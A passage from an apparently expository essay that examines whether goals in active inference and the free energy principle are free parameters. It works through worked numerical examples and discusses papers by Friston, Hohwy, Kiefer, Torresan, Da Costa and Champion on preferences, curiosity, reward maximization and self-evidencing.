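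In a second version, the agent also represents its own future actions, and its prior covers only the state it will end up in. The paper applies this version to a standard problem in control theory, in which a car has to park halfway up one side of a valley. The car's engine is too weak for the climb, so it must first go up the opposite slope to gather momentum. The agent starts out believing that the car will end up in the parking place and infers which actions would lead there. Someone who wanted the car at the bottom of the valley would only have to change the prior probabilities for the final state.

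### When actions have uncertain results

Friston and colleagues say that action in their first version is "exactly the same as action under the optimal policy". This is true if the result of every action is certain and the agent can see clearly which state it is in. Only the result of the action that π prescribes then matches what the agent expects.

This claim can be false when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a man likes eating fish. On the north bank of a lake, he catches one on 40 percent of mornings and nothing on the other 60 percent. The south bank has no fish. His best policy is to go to the north bank.

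The construction turns this policy into the belief that he will have an empty basket with probability 0.6 and a fish with probability 0.4. An empty basket then has a surprise of 0.51 nats and a fish 0.92. His average surprise is 0.67 if he goes to the north bank and 0.51 if he goes to the south bank, where his basket is certain to be empty. So he goes to the south bank every morning and never catches anything.

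The paper's own formula averages logarithms slightly differently, and it gives finite numbers here only if he sometimes misjudges what is in the basket. At an error rate of 1 percent, the north bank scores 2.22 and the south bank 1.86. Lower is better, so he still goes south. Minimizing average surprise fails here because it favors whatever makes the most likely observation certain. When a good policy's most likely result is failure, another action may produce that failure more reliably.

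This is a fault in how the construction copies π, and a defender of free preferences can repair it, for example by giving the man a different prior. If he expects a fish with probability 0.99, his average surprise is 2.77 on the north bank and 4.61 on the south bank, so he goes north. The accurate forecast kept him away from the fish. The new prior is badly wrong as a forecast, since he catches a fish on only 40 percent of mornings, but it works because it is a good target.

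Another way is to change how he compares actions. He could choose the action whose predicted results diverge least from those he expects under π, much as *The anatomy of choice* does for final states. The north bank then has a divergence of zero, because it produces exactly the mixture of fish and empty baskets that he expects. The south bank has a divergence of 0.51. Under this rule, no action can do better than the one π prescribes, and only actions with the same results can tie with it. But the rule needs a separate target for each state the agent might be in, which the usual distribution P(o|C) does not provide.

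### Walking in circles

Friston and colleagues also argue that priors can specify some behavior that rewards cannot. They use the Helmholtz decomposition, a theorem of vector calculus which shows that any smooth flow can be split into a part that follows the slope of some landscape and a part that circulates. In control theory, a value function is such a landscape. The height of each state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, and the agent always moves uphill, so it cannot circle back to where it started. Walking, reading and writing all involve rotational movements, so they conclude that no value function of states can specify these behaviors, while a prior over transitions easily can.

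A small example can test this. A woman walks clockwise around a pond with four benches, at its north, east, south and west ends. At each bench she can walk on, turn back or sit down. Suppose her rewards depend only on which bench she is at. In the version of control theory that the paper uses, her best action is then the one that takes her to the bench with the highest value. Walking on can't always be better than sitting, because each bench would need a higher value than the one before it, and after a full circle the north bench would need a higher value than itself.

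Removing the option to sit doesn't help, because she would still have to prefer east to west at the north bench and west to east at the south bench. So the claim is correct as long as rewards depend only on states.

But rewards can depend on actions as well as states. If the woman gets a reward of 1 for every clockwise step, she will walk around the pond all day. Such a reward fits the standard definitions that Sweeney and colleagues give for control theory and reinforcement learning, in which costs and rewards depend on both the action and the state.

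The same method works for any prior over transitions, if the reward for each step is the logarithm of the step's probability. Suppose the woman's prior gives 0.9 to walking on, 0.05 to turning back and 0.05 to sitting down. A clockwise lap then has a total reward of -0.42, and a counterclockwise lap has -11.98. The total for any path is the logarithm of the path's probability, so the rewards and the prior rank all paths in the same order.

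Preferences over places alone have the same problem as rewards over places alone. If P(o|C) gives each bench a probability of 0.25, walking clockwise and walking anticlockwise fit it equally well, and unequal probabilities lead to the same contradiction at the north and south benches. The problem comes from defining the goal over places instead of the steps between them, and it remains whether the goal is written as a probability or a cost.

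Active inference therefore gains no extra freedom from using priors instead of rewards. This is consistent with the view that preferences are free parameters, because reward functions can already be chosen very freely, but it means the freedom is not specific to active inference.

### Habit or taste

Suppose a man drinks tea on nine mornings out of ten and coffee on the tenth. He may prefer tea, or he may have no preference but a strong habit of drinking tea. Sweeney and colleagues find that one formula underlies several theories of choice, and it shows how completely one explanation can replace the other.

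In this formula, the agent starts with a baseline distribution p0 over its options. It then chooses the distribution p* that minimizes its average loss L plus a penalty for moving away from the baseline, which is the divergence of p* from p0 divided by γ. The solution is

p*(x) = p0(x) exp(-γL(x)) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. A large γ makes the losses more important, and a small one keeps the agent close to its baseline.

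The man's p* is (0.9, 0.1). With γ = 1, it could come from a uniform baseline and a loss for coffee that exceeds the loss for tea by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. It could equally come from a baseline of (0.9, 0.1) and no losses, or from a coffee drinker's baseline of (0.2, 0.8) and a loss for coffee that is about 3.6 nats higher than the loss for tea. For any baseline that gives both drinks some probability, some pair of losses produces exactly this behavior.

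This exchange is more complete than the one between the gardeners Anna and Beth, whose priors about the weather could not reverse the order of their losses. The man's baseline is about the drinks themselves, so it can reverse the order of his losses or replace them entirely. The only exception is an option with a baseline probability of zero, because no finite losses can give it a positive probability.

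Sweeney and colleagues say that p0 encodes "baseline beliefs or preferences", and the word "prior" is ambiguous between the two elsewhere in active inference as well. The exchange shows that a prior can serve as a goal when it is a distribution over things the agent chooses. A weather forecast is not such a distribution, because the agent does not choose the weather.

Both explanations can fit the behavior seen at any single value of γ, but they predict different behavior when γ changes. If γ doubles, the man with a uniform baseline and a taste for tea will drink it 99 percent of the time, while the man with only a habit will still drink it 90 percent of the time.

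Active inference uses this formula to choose actions. The baseline is a distribution of habits, and the loss is the expected free energy, G, which contains the preferences. A modeler who can choose the habits freely can reproduce any distribution of actions by setting γ close to zero, which makes the preferences hardly matter. This makes the theory more flexible but gives little support to the claim that it allows any final goal, because an agent that acts purely from habit may not have a goal. In Sweeney and colleagues' account, the agent also keeps updating its habits to match its past actions, so they don't stay free for long.

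### Four ways to give an agent the same goal

If preferences are free parameters, someone has to set them. Torresan and colleagues say that researchers have given "hardly any attention" to how to do this and how the choice affects an agent. Many researchers borrow the reward signal from a reinforcement-learning environment and treat it as the observation the agent prefers.

In their three-by-three grid, each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right corner in four moves. It could always see which square it was on, but it had to learn what its moves did. With four possible moves at each step, there are 256 plans, and only the six with two moves down and two to the right, in any order, lead to the goal.

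The researchers varied the preferences in two ways. A "hard" goal put nearly all the probability on one square, while a "soft" goal spread it out according to distance from the target. Some agents also had intermediate goals, with a different preferred square for each step, while others had only a final goal. The researchers ran ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

| Preferences | Agents that reached the goal |
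|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, and fewer than ten in several later episodes |
| Hard, final goal only | At least six in most episodes, after a drop around episode 50 |
| Soft, final goal only | At least six in most episodes, after a deeper drop around episode 50 |

Without intermediate goals, agents with soft preferences did slightly better overall: they were at the goal 15 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent for agents with hard preferences.

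Agents with intermediate goals succeeded most often but learned the least about the grid. They settled on one of the six successful plans and kept to it. Agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes but eventually found all six paths, and they learned more about what each move did. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked one of the paths.

Part of this exploration came from the risk term, which favored plans the agents had rarely tried. An agent can only vaguely predict where an unfamiliar plan leads, and a vague prediction diverges less from a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square does.

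Invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a hard goal gives probability 0.92 to the bottom right square and 0.01 to each of the others. The risk is 0.08 nats if the agent is certain of reaching the goal, 4.6 if it is certain of reaching some other square, and 1.9 if it has no idea where it will be. If the agent has only a final goal, even a successful plan is on the wrong square after each of its first three moves, so its total risk is 13.9. A plan whose results the agent can't predict at all has a total risk of only 7.6, so it looks better than the plan that works. With hard intermediate goals, the successful plan is on the preferred square after every move, and its total risk is 0.3.

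In the simulations, another part of the calculation penalized unfamiliar plans, but not always enough to outweigh this effect. The agents without intermediate goals still succeeded fairly often because at each step they added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended each move and made the move with the highest total, rather than simply following their top-ranked plan.

The experiment partly supports the view that preferences are free. The same algorithm ran with all four kinds of preferences, and the choice between them affected how the agents explored and how often they succeeded. But all forty agents had the same final goal, so the experiment varied only how that goal was expressed. The researchers could have picked another goal square by changing the preferred probabilities, but the agents could not have done this themselves. Torresan and colleagues write that, apart from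 a few designs that learn preferences, active inference agents "are not able to learn what they should do".

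## The view that free-energy minimization has its own final goal

In Torresan and colleagues' experiment, people chose the square that the agents had to reach, but no one chooses a squid's goals. Defenders of the free energy principle argue that no one needs to, because a living thing's preferences follow from what kind of thing it is. A squid that persists must keep returning to the states characteristic of squid, so those are the states it prefers. On this view, all living things are fundamentally gathering evidence for their own models ("self-evidencing"), so if that is a goal, they all share it.

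### From existence to self-evidencing

Hohwy (2020) gives a philosophical argument for this view in *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*, starting with what it means for a self-organizing system to exist. A living animal keeps returning to a few of its possible states, whereas a dead one decomposes and its matter scatters over a huge number of them. If a system tends to visit only states 17 to 21, an observer is unlikely to find it in state 87.

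Hohwy defines a system's model by the states the system tends to visit. These states are probable under the model, so they have low surprise, and a system that exists therefore keeps its surprise low. Because its surroundings keep changing, it has to act to return to its usual states. Low surprise is the same as strong evidence for the model, since both mean that what the system senses is highly probable under the model. So anything that exists in this sense is self-evidencing.

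Hohwy says that to tell directly which of its sensations are surprising, a system would have to average over an infinite number of copies of itself in all possible states, so it minimizes free energy instead.

Hohwy regards all this as conceptual analysis, backed by mathematics, that needs no observations of animals. He denies that self-evidencing is an evolutionary adaptation of some organisms, since self-organizing systems could then exist without it. He still holds this position in his forthcoming book, *The self-evidencing agent*, where he presents self-evidencing as a way to describe any self-organizing thing that exists.

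### The dark room

A creature that only avoids surprise should apparently find a dark, empty room, where nothing unpredictable happens, and stay there, even though it would soon starve. *The Problems with Prediction*, which reviews the debate over this "dark-room problem", explains that defenders usually reply that surprise depends on the creature's model. A human body predicts that it will have food and water, so hunger and thirst are surprising.

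This reply works only if the creature's model already favors being fed. A creature whose model favored starving would stay in the room, so defenders have to explain why real creatures' models favor food.

A creature's own past can't fully explain its preferences. *The Problems with Prediction* quotes the critics Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unfamiliar. They also ask whether a wolf that suddenly finds plenty of deer should eat only its usual amount. Defenders can answer that many of a creature's priors come from evolution rather than from its own experience.

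### Where the priors come from

Friston and colleagues use a similar idea to avoid the circularity they attribute to theories based on reward. These theories explain behavior as maximizing value, but value may be nothing more than whatever the behavior maximizes. If a man keeps watering a dead plant, one can say he values watering it, but the only evidence is that he waters it. Friston and colleagues remark that it would be hard to specify a reward function that explains why someone is reading their paper.

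Their solution is a hierarchy of processes that run at different speeds. A creature's beliefs about its present situation change quickly, through activity in its neurons. The parameters of its model change more slowly, through learning, and the structure of the model changes more slowly still, as the brain develops. At the slowest level, natural selection may act as a form of Bayesian model selection, a statistical method that compares whole models by how well they account for the data. Each level supplies priors to the faster one below it, and all the levels maximize the same quantity, the evidence for the model averaged over time.

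The value of an observation is then the logarithm of its probability under the model. A person would inherit a preference for a body temperature of 37°C, for example, because ancestors with very different target temperatures left fewer descendants.

This explains more than saying that the man values being warm, because it refers to events before he was born rather than to his own behavior. But the improvement comes from the evolutionary history, which someone with a reward-based theory could also cite by saying that natural selection shaped the man's reward function.

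The reasoning is also circular at the top of the hierarchy. Natural selection favors certain models because they belong to things that persisted, but persistence is what the theory is meant to explain. *The Problems with Prediction* quotes an exchange in which Thornton complains that the reply to the dark-room problem makes the hypothesis "true by definition". Friston answers that "the tautology here is deliberate" and compares free energy to adaptive fitness, which also describes whatever survives. Another critic, Klein, objects that tautologies don't explain why things happen.

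### A prior about where to look

Friston and colleagues also derive one kind of prior from the principle itself. They assume that every biological system must keep its sensations and their hidden causes from dispersing over many states. The measure of this dispersal is entropy, which has two parts:

H(o, s) = H(o) + H(s|o)

H(o) is the average surprise of the agent's observations, and H(s|o) is its average uncertainty about the hidden states given those observations. The agent can act to lower H(o), but it can't act directly on H(s|o) because it doesn't know the hidden states. So the agent is given a prior belief that it will sample the world in the way that leaves it least uncertain, and its actions make this belief come true.

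They use this to explain eye movements. Suppose a reader sees a blurred word that is equally likely to be "form" or "from". Looking at the first letter would leave her with 0.69 nats of uncertainty, while looking at the second would leave none. She expects to look at the second letter, so her eyes move there.

In this example, though, the total entropy gives her no reason to prefer the second letter. The first letter is certain to be an "f", so it carries no surprise, while the second letter carries 0.69 nats, but the two parts add up to 0.69 nats wherever she looks. She is curious only if one minimizes the second part separately, as the paper does, or adds the assumption that knowing the word will spare her surprises later.

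Even if the derivation succeeds, it only gives the agent a preference for information. It can't explain why a person would rather be warm than cold, because entropy depends on how spread out a distribution is, not on where it is centered. If a body spends 90 percent of its time at 37°C and 5 percent each at 36°C and 38°C, the entropy is 0.39 nats. The entropy is the same if those temperatures are 20°C, 19°C and 21°C. Avoiding dispersal favors a narrow range of temperatures, but which range depends on facts about human bodies.

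### Hohwy's account of normativity

Hohwy asks how a purely physical system could make a mistake. Suppose an animal always reacts to dogs in a certain way and one day reacts that way to a sheep. It may have mistaken the sheep for a dog, or its concept may have been "dog or sheep" all along. Its past behavior fits both explanations. The same puzzle arises for goals. If an animal usually avoids a high heart rate and one day lets its heart race, it may have broken its own policy, or its policy may have allowed exceptions.

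Hohwy sees the complete class theorem as another case of this problem. He states it without the condition that the behavior must be admissible, but his worry doesn't depend on the theorem. If a theorist can revise an agent's priors after every odd decision, no decision will count as a mistake.

His solution is that a system that exists minimizes free energy over time, which brings its beliefs closer to the ones prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard for how much weight to give to evidence and to prior belief. So what the system would do, given its physical makeup, tends towards what it should do. It can still go wrong on particular occasions, because free energy only has to fall on average.

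One could object that "minimize free energy" is itself a rule, which a system could follow wrongly. Hohwy answers that, for a self-organizing system, following this rule is the same as existing, so both "would" and "should" reduce to the "is" of existence.

However, Bayes' rule is a standard for beliefs, so it determines how an animal should weigh the evidence that it is cold, but not whether it should try to be warm. An animal whose model favored cold could meet the standard just as well by correctly inferring it was too warm and moving into the shade. So Hohwy's standard, as he states it, applies equally to animals with opposite preferences.

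Hohwy also rejects the idea that systems minimize surprise to survive, because this would treat survival as a goal known in advance, and he wants systems to infer their own goals. In the forthcoming book, he says that people can explore and shape their own preferences and that self-evidencing allows for vast differences between individuals. On his version of the view, all agents self-evidence but need not prefer the same outcomes.

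### A goal or a description

Even if every agent minimizes free energy, agents may not be pursuing this as a goal. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, a reply to a 2025 book by Kirchhoff, Friston writes that the brain looks "as if" it is making sense of its sensations with a generative model. By "as if", he means that the mathematics of neural activity, at a suitable scale, is equivalent to the mathematics of inference. He compares this to describing the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. This description is exact for an astronomer who studies the moon's movement, but someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters.

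Hohwy compares the free energy principle to Hamilton's principle in physics, which says that a mechanical system moves so that a quantity called action is stationary, meaning that small changes to the path hardly affect it. A thrown ball obeys this principle, but Hohwy points out that a projectile doesn't compute anything. It would be odd to call stationary action the ball's final goal. Friston thinks the equivalence between neural activity and inference permits an interpretation in terms of purposes. But even if a brain can be described as pursuing something, it doesn't follow that minimizing free energy is its final goal.

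### Entropy as a motive

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, proposes a different universal motive. He asks what an artificial agent would need in order to value anything at all, and answers with a theory of living things. He argues that they maximize entropy under constraints, and that these constraints function like rewards.

This seems to contradict Friston and colleagues, who say that living things keep their entropy low. But free energy, in the form Kiefer uses, is an energy term minus an entropy term:

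F = E[-ln P(s)] - H(Q)

Here Q is the distribution of the system's states, E is an average under Q, and P represents the constraints. Suppose a cat's constraints give probability 0.6 to the sofa, 0.3 to the windowsill and 0.1 to the garden wall. If the cat never leaves the sofa, F is 0.51 nats. If it divides its time in those proportions, F is zero. The constraints limit the cat to a few places, and the entropy term favors variety among them. If P gave all three places the same probability, F would be lowest when the cat spent equal time in each. Kiefer uses this uniform case to represent the whole universe, which tends towards thermal equilibrium.

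He concludes that self-preservation at all costs is not the essence of agency. Living things avoid death because their usual states are local minima of free energy, and dying would mean climbing out of one. But he thinks the deeper tendency of life is towards change, and he compares rigid devotion to one's present form to cancer. He also argues that today's digital agents lack this motive, and that simulating free energy minimization on an ordinary computer would not be enough. A computer has to suppress random fluctuations in its circuits to run a program correctly, whereas he thinks such fluctuations help drive action in a living body.

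If Kiefer is right, all living things share a motive, but that motive doesn't determine which particular outcomes they seek. He accepts that, on his account, plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings. Specific values act as constraints. He says that agreement about concrete goals arguably requires agents of a comparable scale, and that agreement about matters such as taste or politics depends on similarities in culture and learning. These constraints serve the same function as prior preferences, and they account for all the differences between a person's goals and those of plankton.

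### Any stable pattern will do

The main objection to the existence argument is that if it defines a system's preferred distribution as the one the system tends to occupy, then "continue to exist" means "continue to do what you do", and any stable pattern satisfies that goal.

Suppose Tom spends nine evenings out of ten at home and the tenth in the pub, while his brother Will does the reverse. Each man's average surprise is 0.33 nats under a model that matches his own habits and 2.08 nats under a model that matches his brother's, so both are equally good at gathering evidence for their own models. If Tom adopted Will's habits and kept to them for years, his model would change to match them, and his average surprise would return to 0.33 nats.

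The same holds for any stable distribution, because the model that matches a distribution always gives the lowest average surprise. So knowing that Tom keeps his surprise low relative to his own model does not help us predict where he spends his evenings.

The definition may also include things that seem to have no goals. Hohwy notes that tornadoes may be in the kind of steady state the principle describes, and that some versions of the principle apply to everything. He limits his own discussion to systems for which questions about learning and mistakes normally arise.

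### What survival excludes

The best reply is that a living body can't settle into just any stable pattern. Tom can spend his time at the pub instead of at home, but he can't keep his core temperature at 20°C for years. He would die under most distributions over his temperature, blood sugar and other vital quantities. This gives the view content, because it lets us predict that Tom will try to get warm if he falls into a frozen lake, even if we have never seen him before.

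But the need to survive can rule out most preferences and still leave many. Suppose a creature's preferences can be described by answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and it can survive only with particular answers to three of them. That rules out 896 of the 1,024 combinations and leaves 128. With twenty questions and the same three requirements, survival still rules out seven-eighths of the combinations but leaves 131,072.

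Even the preferences that survival requires may be only instrumental. A composer who cares only about finishing a symphony has to eat until it is done, but she may be willing to die afterward.

Friston and colleagues' hierarchy doesn't imply that every individual has staying alive as its final goal. In the hierarchy, honeybees get their priors from natural selection, which can favor a prior that leads to a bee's own death. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but it may help to save the colony.

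The reply also relies on facts about bodies that the free energy principle does not supply. Nave (2022) writes in the thesis *Every body's gotta eat* that the principle analyzes biological existence in terms of the stability of certain essential variables. According to its subtitle, autonomous systems "can't live on prediction-error minimization alone". If so, prediction-error minimization alone does not explain how an organism stays alive.

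Outside biology, the need to survive often rules out almost no preferences. A thermostat lasts about as long whether its owner sets it to 15°C or 25°C. The program in Torresan and colleagues' experiment would have run just as well with another goal square, because its continued existence depended on a computer and the people who ran it. A robot that had to find its own power and repair itself would be more like an organism. We could expect it to prefer a charged battery, but its other preferences would be as open as Tom's choice of how to spend his evenings.

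Defenders can answer that thermostats and simple programs are not the kind of system they mean. Hohwy suggests distinguishing systems that can choose plans by modeling expected free energy from those that can't. This would exclude the thermostat but apparently not the agents in the grid, which choose their moves this way. He adds that mechanical systems don't qualify if a designer has fixed their possible actions in advance, which might exclude the grid agents too. Kiefer excludes all conventional digital agents. Such restrictions preserve the link between existing and having certain preferences, but the view then no longer covers the artificial agents whose preferences people can most easily choose.

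## Which behaviors preferences alone can produce

There may be behavior that no choice of preferences can produce, even if an agent can be given any preferences at all. The preferences, P(o|C), appear in only one of the two terms of expected free energy. The other term rewards information, and changing the preferences changes neither that term nor the procedure for turning scores into actions.

### What one bit is worth

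Suppose a woman's train will leave from platform 1 or platform 2, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She can sit in the waiting room, where she learns nothing, or stand in the hall, where a board shows the platform. Reading the board would give her one bit of information, or 0.693 nats. Her preferences concern only whether she sits or stands. They are flat over what she reads, including reading nothing. To isolate the effect of curiosity, they are also flat over whether she catches the train.

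If her preferences give 0.6 to sitting and 0.4 to standing, sitting has an expected free energy of 0.51. Standing has 0.92 minus 0.69 for the information, or about 0.22, so she stands and reads the board. If her preferences are 0.9 and 0.1, sitting has 0.11 and standing has 1.61, so she stays in her seat. She gets up only if her preference for sitting is less than twice her preference for standing, because the one bit she gains from the board lowers the expected free energy of standing by ln 2.

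Preferences can also apply to the board itself. Suppose she is indifferent between sitting and standing, but her preferences assign probability 0.6 to seeing no platform number and only 0.2 to seeing each of the two numbers. Seeing a number is then 1.10 nats worse than seeing none, and any penalty above 0.693 nats stops her from ever looking.

A large enough penalty can outweigh any amount of curiosity, because learning which of n equally likely possibilities is true yields at most ln n nats. Learning which of a thousand station platforms is the right one, for example, yields at most 6.9 nats. Preferences therefore control how much influence curiosity has but not its form, since every agent gets a bonus of one nat for each nat it expects to learn.

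The fixed form matters when preferences give two plans the same score. Suppose the hall has two boards, one accurate and one broken, and the woman knows which is which. The broken board shows 1 or 2 at random. Both boards show each number half the time, so any preferences over the numbers score them equally. Only the accurate board gives her the 0.693 nats of information, so she reads that one.

No preferences over the numbers can make her read the broken board, or even make her indifferent between the two boards. In general, if two plans lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, P(o|C) cancels out and the agent chooses the more informative plan. To build an agent that reads the broken board, a modeler would have to count standing in front of it as an outcome and give that outcome a high preferred probability.

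### Imitating curiosity with rewards

Small changes to rewards can make an agent without curiosity behave as if it had some. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that starts in the middle of a maze with two upper arms and a lower arm, and has two moves. One upper arm pays $1,000 for each step the agent spends there and the other costs $1,000. The agent doesn't know which is which, but a cue in the lower arm reveals it.

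Da Costa and colleagues' active inference agent visits the cue first and then collects the money. An agent that looks only at the expected reward of its next move is indifferent between all four places, so it chooses its first move at random. They point out that two small changes, charging $1 for staying in the middle and increasing the loss from $1,000 to $1,001, would make it copy the active inference agent.

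They object that there is no basis for choosing $1,001 over, say, $1,005, and that tuning rewards by hand is impractical in complex environments. These are good reasons to build curiosity into the formula, but they don't show that active inference can produce behavior that rewards can't.

They also say that the active inference agent prefers the cue to a gamble on an upper arm because expected free energy is risk-averse. But in their formula, log preferences of +1,000 and -1,000 average to zero, which is also the value of the cue. By this calculation the two first moves tie, and the active inference agent, too, would need a slightly larger loss to prefer the cue.

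### Reward maximization as a limit

Preferences can also make an active inference agent behave like a pure reward maximizer. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove when this happens. They begin with an agent that always knows which state it is in and what its actions do. There is nothing hidden to learn about, so expected free energy reduces to the risk term:

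G(plan) = -E[ln C(s)] - H

C(s) is the preferred probability of state s, and H is the entropy of the future states the agent predicts. The preferences are a softmax of the states' rewards, with inverse temperature β. As β grows, the preferences concentrate on the states with the highest reward.

Da Costa and colleagues show that in the limit as β goes to infinity, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent picks the one with the greatest entropy, which commits it least to a particular future. The result also covers agents with hidden states if they infer those states exactly. These agents break ties partly in favor of plans with informative observations.

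A large finite β is often enough. Apart from a constant, G equals -β times the expected reward, minus H. Since H can't exceed a fixed maximum, a sufficiently large β makes any difference in expected reward decisive. For the woman choosing a dessert, ordering the cake has an expected reward 0.4 units higher than letting the waiter decide, but letting the waiter decide adds 0.5 nats of entropy. So she orders the cake at any temperature 1/β below about 0.8.

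For any reward function over states, some preferences make the agent choose a plan with the highest expected reward. These preferences make the information term (curiosity) negligible, so it doesn't limit which rewards the agent can pursue. This supports the view that preferences are free parameters.

### When the best plan has to wait

Choosing the best plan does not always maximize reward, because a plan in active inference is a fixed sequence of actions, while a policy can assign an action to each state the agent may reach. A policy is Bellman-optimal if, from every state and at every time, no other policy has a higher expected total reward.

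The standard scheme gives every plan a score G and a weight of exp(-G). It then adds the weights of all plans that begin with the same action and takes the action with the largest total. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit, this is Bellman-optimal when the agent plans one step ahead but not when it plans further. The sum includes plans that the agent would abandon once it saw where it was.

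Suppose a man wants bread. He can take a bus that is equally likely to leave him at the north or south gate of a park, depending on traffic. The bakery is on the left from the north gate and on the right from the south gate. He can see which gate he has arrived at, so he can always get bread if he takes the bus. He can also walk to a supermarket that has bread on 70 percent of days.

But a fixed plan has to specify the turn in advance, so "bus, then left" and "bus, then right" each succeed only half the time. With a reward of 1 for bread and β = 5, each of these plans scores -3.19 and going to the supermarket scores -4.11, omitting a constant shared by every plan. He chooses the plan with the lowest score, so he walks to the supermarket. Sharpening his preferences makes this worse, because the supermarket's lead grows by 0.2 for each unit added to β.

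A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, solves the problem by working backwards. It first finds the best last action for every state he might reach, then scores earlier actions assuming he will take those last actions. At the north gate he would turn left, and at the south gate he would turn right. The bus now has a score of -5.69, which is lower than the supermarket's unchanged -4.11, so he takes the bus.

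Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit this procedure coincides with backward induction, so it is Bellman-optimal for any finite number of steps. They assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers hidden states exactly. They note that the published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximate inference to save computation, so how well it maximizes reward in practice depends on how accurate the inference is.

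A modeler could also get the man onto the bus without changing the scheme, by giving him separate preferences for his first step. With β = 5, this works if those preferences make each park gate more than about 2.5 times as probable as the supermarket. Torresan and colleagues' intermediate goals worked much the same way.

However, these preferences no longer describe what he wants. Someone reading them would conclude that he likes standing at park gates. His trip to the bakery could come from wanting bread and planning well, or from wanting to be at a gate first and planning badly. Changing preferences can therefore reproduce the right behavior while misstating the final goal.

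### Preferences that no state can satisfy

The theorems about reward use preferences over states, while the woman at the station has preferences over outcomes. One kind cannot always be converted into the other. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) found in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that in one formulation only some preferences over observations fit the agent's model.

Researchers write expected free energy in four ways. Two of them add ambiguity to risk, measured over states in one case and over observations in the other. The third uses information gain and pragmatic value, like the formula for the woman at the station. The fourth subtracts the entropy of future states from an average cost. Champion and colleagues try to derive all four from a single definition by assuming that the preferred distribution has the same likelihood of observations given states, P(o|s), as the agent's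 model.

Suppose a dog wags its tail 80 percent of the time when it is content and 30 percent of the time when it isn't. Its owner wants to see it wagging with probability 0.95. If p is her preferred probability that the dog is content, then her preferred probability of wagging has to be

0.8p + 0.3(1 - p)

This is always between 0.3 and 0.8. To reach 0.95, p would have to be 1.3, which would make the probability that the dog is discontented -0.3, so no belief about the dog's state implies the preference she started with.

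A 2026 version of the paper gives a similar example in which one state produces an observation with probability 0.6, another produces it with probability 0.4, and the agent's preferences assign it probability 0.8. Champion and colleagues calculate that the matching preferences over states would be 2 and -1, which are not probabilities. They show that the allowed preferences over observations are exactly the weighted averages of the distributions that the individual states produce. If every state produces its own observation with certainty, all preferences are allowed.

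The limits depend on what the agent's model contains. If the dog's owner ties a string to its tail and adds a state to her model in which she pulls the string and the tail always wags, the allowed range becomes 0.3 to 1, which includes 0.95. The range restricts only how strongly she can prefer the wagging itself. Her preference for a contented dog, p, can be as close to 1 as she likes.

It also changes the example at the station. The woman had separate preferences for her position and for what she reads. If she prefers the three possible readings (no number, 1 and 2) equally, her preferences give a probability of 0.4 to sitting in the waiting room while reading a platform number. No state in her model can produce that combination, so her preferences don't meet the condition.

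Suppose instead that they come from preferences over states, with 0.6 for sitting and 0.4 for standing, and that she doesn't care which platform the train uses. Standing and reading 1 then has a preferred probability of 0.2, as does standing and reading 2. The negative log of that probability is 1.61 nats, and subtracting 0.69 for the information she gains leaves 0.92. Sitting remains at 0.51, so she now stays in her seat. She would look at the board only if she preferred standing to sitting.

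The formula still includes the bonus for information, but the preference for standing is split across two readings, which cancels the bonus exactly. The ratio is therefore 2 when preferences are set directly over outcomes and 1 when the same preferences have to be derived from states. How much curiosity affects an agent depends partly on how a modeler specifies its goals.

### Keeping the target separate

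In the 2026 version, Champion and colleagues use separate distributions for predictions and preferences instead of using P(o) for both. The preference distribution, or target, is not part of the generative model.

They also show what can go wrong if the two are mixed. Suppose the target shares both the model's likelihood, P(o|s), and its rule for inferring states from observations, P(s|o). By Bayes' theorem, P(s|o) is proportional to the likelihood times the probability of the state, which is P(s) in the model and P(s|C) in the target. The shared likelihood cancels, so P(s) is proportional to P(s|C), and because both sum to one, they must be equal. An owner who thinks her dog is as likely to be content as not would then have to want it to be content only half the time. Champion and colleagues find a derivation with this problem in Parr and Friston's paper on generalised free energy, but say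 that more recent accounts avoid it.

Separating the target removes this problem but not the restriction on preferences, because the target still shares the model's likelihood. According to Champion and colleagues, the restriction matters only when someone needs preferences over both states and observations. Working programs can use preferences over just one of them, so they are unaffected, though their results don't always carry over from one formula to the other.

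The formula based on risk over observations can recover all four ways of writing expected free energy, but reportedly no one has derived it from first principles for the general case. The formula based on risk over states can be derived from the assumption that the agent aims to reach its preferred states, but it recovers only two of the four. So a modeler who sets preferences directly over observations can choose any distribution but has to use the formula with the weaker justification.

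*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* includes preferences over states in its main formula as a separate factor. For preferences over observations, it defines a second score, which it treats as a distinct cost function. This score combines those preferences with the agent's own beliefs about which state each observation would indicate, instead of with the shared likelihood. The paper doesn't discuss the restriction, which doesn't seem to arise here because this combination is a valid distribution for any preferences.

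If the owner thinks the dog is equally likely to be content or not, wagging raises her probability that it is content to 73 percent, and a still tail lowers it to 22 percent. Combining these beliefs with her preference of 0.95 for wagging gives a target in which a contented dog wags 98 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent in her model. This mismatch is acceptable if the target only describes what she wants.

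This approach keeps the curiosity term fixed. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* specifies the form of the epistemic factors so that minimizing variational free energy reproduces expected free energy plus a penalty for complexity. A modeler could replace these factors, but the agent would then minimize a different quantity. The paper presents no simulations, so how well the method works in practice is unknown.

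### Preferences over times, histories and actions

Richer preferences can produce behavior that preferences over single outcomes can't. Suppose a man drinks either tea or coffee each day. If his preferences are the same every day, they can make him favor one drink, but not tea on weekdays and coffee at weekends. Separate preferences for each day can produce that pattern.

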